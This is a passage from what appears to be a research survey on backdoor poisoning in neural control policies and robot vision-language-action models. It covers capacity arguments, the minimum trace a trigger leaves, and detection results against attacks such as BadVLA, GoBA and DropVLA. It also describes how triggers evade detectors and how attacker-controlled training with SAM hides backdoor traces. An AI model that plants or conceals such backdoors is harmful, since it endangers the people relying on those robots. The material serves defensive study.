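The trigger stood out in Vyas and colleagues' lava agent but not in Wang and colleagues' traffic controller, although both groups examined 256 units. The triggers and detectors also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that width alone doesn't decide whether a backdoor is visible.

Size probably affects whether a network has the capacity to learn a backdoor. The training method and the trigger's position relative to the clean data seem to matter more than size for whether that backdoor leaves a separable trace.

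### Room for a backdoor

Tran and colleagues gave an intuitive reason why a large network should learn a backdoor easily and leave a trace. If a photograph of a plane has one added pixel and the label "bird", everything except the pixel points to "plane", so training strengthens whatever features respond to the pixel. A network with many more parameters than the task needs can build these features without disturbing the ones it uses for clean images. As the response to the pixel grows, the hidden-layer activations of triggered images move away from those of clean images. This would explain why their method failed on raw pixels and worked on activations.

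They didn't test the role of size directly, but they repeated the experiments on VGG, a type of image network that typically has many times more parameters than the small ResNet in their main tests. In many cases, the VGG network failed to learn the backdoor when the poisoned images equalled 5% of the target class, which was usually enough for the ResNet. The larger type did not learn backdoors more readily here, though the two designs differ in more than size.

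*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formally defines spare room as memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in any combination without changing its answers on normal data. The paper proves that a backdoor poisoning attack cannot succeed if this capacity is zero for the inputs an attacker can produce. If the capacity is at least one, an attack exists, and a capacity of k allows k backdoors at once.

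Spare capacity can come from an input that never varies in normal operation. Suppose a classifier answers "left" or "right" according to the sign of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are sensor readings. If the third sensor always reads zero in normal operation, w₃ can have any value without affecting any normal answer. An attacker can make w₃ very large and then force either answer by changing the third reading. If all three readings vary freely, any change to the ratios between the weights alters some normal answers, so the attacker no longer has this spare capacity.

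So the capacity depends on the data as well as the network. Adding units can't reduce it, because a larger network can compute the same function as a smaller one if the extra units' outgoing weights are zero. But small controllers evidently have enough capacity to learn a backdoor, since the UNIDOOR policies did so with only 64 units per hidden layer.

The theorems also concern only whether a backdoor can exist, not where the network stores it. A network with plenty of room could store one in separate units or spread it across units that it also uses for clean inputs. The theorems require the backdoored classifier to agree with the clean one on normal data. A trigger that sometimes occurs in normal operation, such as the lava cross, breaks this condition because the planted behaviour is wrong on some normal inputs. An attacker who plants such a trigger has to accept a few extra failures,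 however large the network is.

### More units do not add dimensions

The traffic controller has 256 units in each hidden layer, but it calculates all their activations from the same three inputs. As the inputs vary, each layer's activations therefore trace out a surface with at most three dimensions. This surface can bend through the larger activation space, just as a crumpled sheet of paper can reach into every corner of a room while remaining two-dimensional. Adding units enlarges the space but doesn't raise the limit on the surface's dimensions. That limit is 11 for the hopping robot and 17 for Half-Cheetah and Walker2D.

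The sheet can be crumpled, so its points may still vary along many more than three straight directions, and a spectral method may find a useful one among them. However, a trigger made of ordinary values lies on the same sheet as the clean data, often close to clean points. How close depends on how steep the network is. For tanh units, or units that replace negative numbers with zero, two inputs that differ by Δs produce second-layer activations that differ by at most

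|Δh| ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · |Δs|

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector. If a clean sample lies very near the trigger, the triggered activations can be far from the clean ones only if the weights are large.

The number of inputs affects how close a trigger is likely to be to the nearest clean sample. If 80,000 samples were spread evenly over the ranges of three sensors, neighbours would be about 1/43 of each range apart, because 43³ is roughly 80,000. One million samples spread over 17 sensors would be nearly half a range apart. Real data are not spread evenly, since a walking robot repeats similar strides, but the estimate suggests that a three-sensor controller has few empty places for a trigger, while a robot with 17 sensors has many.

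Empty space alone does not seem to be enough for detection. Gong and colleagues' median triggers probably created combinations that the robots rarely reach, yet both detection methods missed most of them, and the results depended heavily on the training algorithm.

In Breakout, by contrast, a conspicuous trigger such as a corner patch adds a dimension that the clean data don't use, because the pixels there never change in clean play. The network can respond to the patch without moving along the clean surface.

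### The smallest trace a trigger can leave

A trigger that changes the action must leave some trace in the last hidden layer, and for most controllers it is easy to calculate the minimum. Suppose the action is a linear function of the last hidden activations, a = Wh + c. If the trigger changes the activations by Δh and the action by D, the constant c cancels out and D = WΔh. Since W can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most ‖W‖, it follows that

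|Δh| ≥ |D| / ‖W‖

In the cart example from the first section, the output weights were (2, −1, 0.5, −1). With a single motor, ‖W‖ is the length of this vector, 2.5. To change the action from 0.45 to full force left, or −1, a trigger must change it by 1.45, so the activations must move by at least 1.45/2.5 = 0.58. The smallest such change moves them from (0.7, 0, 0.3, 1.1) to about (0.24, 0.23, 0.18, 1.33), which are all ordinary values.

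This minimum doesn't help a detector, because the same formula applies to every legitimate change of action. When the pole starts to fall to the left, a clean policy also has to switch from a moderate push right to full force left, which moves its activations by at least 0.58. Switching across its full range of forces, from −1 to 1, moves them by at least 0.8. A defender who flagged every movement of 0.58 would flag normal control of the cart. Rescaling the output weights wouldn't help, because it changes the minimum for triggered and legitimate movements by the same factor.

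A detector has to rely on whatever the trigger does to the activations beyond the minimum the attack needs. In the original example, the activations moved a distance of 1.78, to (0, 1.6, 0, 0.9). The component along the output weights, 1.18, changes the action and overshoots the motor limit. The component perpendicular to the weights, 1.34, has no effect on the action. An attacker doesn't need this second component, but ordinary training may produce it anyway.

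The width of the last hidden layer matters for this second component. If a policy controls six motors and has 256 units in that layer, at most six directions affect the action, and a trigger could leave a trace in the remaining 250 or more without changing the action. With 64 units, at least 58 such directions would remain. A wider layer therefore has more directions that could hold a trace, but the trigger won't necessarily use any of them.

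### Policies with billions of parameters

If size were decisive, backdoors should be easy to find in vision-language-action policies, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *TMT* (2026) tests a detector on three such policies. The main one, OpenVLA-OFT, builds on a model with about 7 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as a hopping-robot policy with two layers of 256 units.

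The detector learns only from clean rollouts. Its two parts both work on tokens, the lists of numbers inside the policy that represent pieces of the image and words of the instruction.

1. One part checks the tokens as they enter the main stack of layers. During training, it receives clean tokens mixed with random noise and learns to predict the direction from tokens to noise. For tokens without noise, the best prediction is the tokens themselves with their signs reversed, so a large error means that the tokens are unfamiliar. It also receives the average of the previous step's tokens as context.
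2. The other part predicts how the tokens change from one layer to the next. During operation, it watches one pair of neighbouring layers and averages the largest prediction errors there.

The detector raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The researchers tested it against three attacks on a set of ten simulated household tasks. BadVLA uses a white patch in the image to make the robot fail. GoBA uses a physical box in the scene to make the robot pursue the attacker's goal, such as picking up the box. DropVLA combines a red dot with the word "carefully" in the instruction to make the gripper open. In one test, the detector had clean rollouts from all ten tasks, and in the other it had them from only three and had to work on the other seven.

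| Attack | Triggered runs caught, familiar tasks | Clean runs rejected, familiar tasks | Triggered runs caught, new tasks | Clean runs rejected, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 95.4% | 0.6% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | 100% | 1.25% | 73.6% | 0% |

On new tasks, the detector missed more than a quarter of the DropVLA runs and rejected about one clean GoBA run in twelve. DropVLA still left a trace, because the area under the ROC curve was 1.00, meaning that nearly every triggered run scored higher than nearly every clean one. A lower threshold would have caught most of the missed runs, but a defender without triggered examples couldn't have known that.

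The part that checks incoming tokens was much less reliable on its own. On new tasks, it caught every run with the white patch, 15% of the DropVLA runs and 0.6% of the GoBA runs. The policy design and detector were the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from the attack. This resembles the results on small controllers, where an artificial patch was often visible and an ordinary-looking trigger usually wasn't.

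The figures for new tasks also assume that the detector has already processed an attack. It selects the pair of layers to monitor after its token part flags a suspicious run on a familiar task and the layer errors confirm it. A defender whose first triggered run happens on a new task wouldn't know which pair to monitor.

The same tests include DUP-MS, a method from language models that combines Mahalanobis distances with spectral statistics of the differences between layers. Of the methods compared, it is the most similar to spectral signatures. On new tasks it caught 0%, 4.9% and 1.6% of the triggered runs for BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA. For BadVLA its area under the ROC curve was 0.001, which means that almost every triggered run looked more normal than almost every clean one. So a model with billions of parameters can show the same reversal that Dai and colleagues saw on Walker2D, where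 triggered samples lay nearer the centre than clean ones. *TMT* adapted the competing methods itself and made the comparison after the fact, so the adaptations may not show each method at its best.

They also ran GoBA on a physical robot arm, training the detector on clean rollouts from two tasks and testing it on two others. It caught every triggered run and rejected no clean ones. A much simpler method that reads only the robot's own state did the same, which suggests that the test was easy. The published percentages fit a total of 60 clean runs, so the detector's actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%.

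In simulation, the detector caught 83% of triggered runs on OpenVLA-OFT, 88% on π₀.₅ and 83% on VLA-Adapter, three policies of different sizes attacked with GoBA. VLA-Adapter's developers describe it as tiny by the standards of the field. The policies also differ in design and training, but the results show no sign that backdoors are easier to detect in larger networks.

### The same width, different training

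No published experiment seems to vary only the width or depth of a controller and measure how well its triggered samples separate. The most useful indirect evidence comes from *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which varied the training and used 64 units in every hidden layer in its main experiments. It tested seven measures against plasticity loss, the tendency of networks that train for a long time on changing data to lose their ability to learn. The study combined these measures with four attacks and 47 planted behaviours on nine control tasks, from cart-pole to simulated robots. With further combinations of measures, it covers 14,664 cases.

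To find out whether the trigger uses the same parts of the network as clean inputs, they calculated, for each of 64 states, the direction in which the weights would have to move to change the network's output, then compared these directions. A value near 0 means that the outputs for two states depend on the weights in unrelated ways, and a value near 1 means that they do so in almost the same way. In a policy without any of the measures, the triggered state scored close to 0 against the clean ones. With spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, it scored close to 1.

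This fits the limit on |Δh| above. Spectral normalization keeps ‖W₁‖ small, which limits how far a trigger can push the activations from those of nearby clean inputs. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, also brought the representation of the triggered state closer to those of clean states. Activation clustering would probably work less well on normalized policies than on unnormalized ones of the same size. However, the gradient comparison shows only one case, which the researchers call typical, and the main experiments don't include an activation detector.

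Ma, Lin and colleagues explain the change as a compression of the network's representations. They support this with the effective rank, which measures how evenly a weight matrix spreads its strength over different directions. It is 4 if four directions share the strength equally and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Of the eight settings, spectral normalization gave the highest effective rank on average. The researchers measured the rank on the weights, so this is weaker evidence about activations than it sounds. Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix by a single number, which doesn't change its effective rank, so any increase must have come indirectly, through training.

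The measures had little effect on attacks during training from scratch. They had more effect when the attacker started with a trained policy, where clipping large weights lowered the attack success rate by an average of 17% and spectral normalization lowered it by 12%. The researchers think a trained network is less flexible, so the attacker has to fit the backdoor into weights that the ordinary task already uses. This supports the capacity argument, but only for how easily a network learns a backdoor. Spare capacity here depends on what the network has already learned as well as on its width.

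One measure, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), looks for weights at which small changes don't increase the training loss much. On the three robot tasks, SAM raised the attack success rate on finished policies from 18% to 33%, or to 42% when combined with weight clipping and spectral normalization. Most of these attacks still failed, so the results may not apply to backdoors that work every time.

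The study also suggests a different kind of trace, the sharpness of the loss, which is how sensitive it is to small changes in the weights. Backdoor training made the loss much sharper, and the range of sharpness over training grew by 635%. A developer could watch for sudden spikes during training, but sharpness differs a lot between tasks and can rise for harmless reasons. This check also wouldn't help a buyer of a finished policy. An attacker who controls the training could use SAM, which cut the sharpness in backdoored policies to about 2% of its previous level and strengthened the backdoor.

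To isolate the effect of size, a researcher could train policies for the same robot on the same poisoned data with layers of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 units, repeating each size several times with a conspicuous trigger and with an ordinary one. The researcher would then train a simple classifier on the true labels to separate triggered activations from clean ones. This would show whether a network has no trace or has one that clustering misses.

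### Watching the actions instead

A detector that uses only a policy's outputs doesn't depend on how the hidden layers store the backdoor. Yu and colleagues chose this approach because triggers take many forms, from pixel patches to sequences of moves, but all the attacks they examined shifted the policy's action probabilities. They argue that a policy has to bias these probabilities for the backdoor to work reliably, which would explain the drift they saw even without a trigger.

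Their score for one time step is

drift = ½ · Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability of action k at that step, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to σₖ to avoid division by zero.) Suppose the cart could only push left or right, and each probability averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A step with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would score 5.1, against an average of 1 in clean runs. The score has one term per action, so it is the same size for a policy with 64 hidden units as for one with billions of parameters.

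The detector combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps that have rare drift values, and flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs. It should therefore flag about 5% of clean runs. Backdoors scattered the scores in the Atari games, but in a simulated sumo match the backdoored policies' scores were unusually concentrated, so competitive games needed a separate version of the method.

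The calculation of the smallest trace gives another reason to watch the outputs, because an attacker may be able to avoid every change to the activations except the part that changes the action, but can't avoid changing the action. But that change is easy to see only if the planted action is unusual. In the GoBA attack, the robot reaches for an object, grasps it and carries it as it would in a normal run, and several detectors of abnormal behaviour missed the attack. In the traffic attack, gentle acceleration was wrong only because of the gap to the car ahead. Yu and colleagues haven't yet tested their method against attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

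Scoring states and actions together, as PolicyGuard does, could catch an ordinary action in the wrong situation. Guo and Huang prove that their uncertainty score falls to zero for any state and action from normal operation, provided the defender collects enough clean runs. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that triggered steps score high. If a trigger is ordinary enough to appear by chance in the clean runs, the planted action becomes part of the data that define normal behaviour, and collecting more runs makes it look more familiar.
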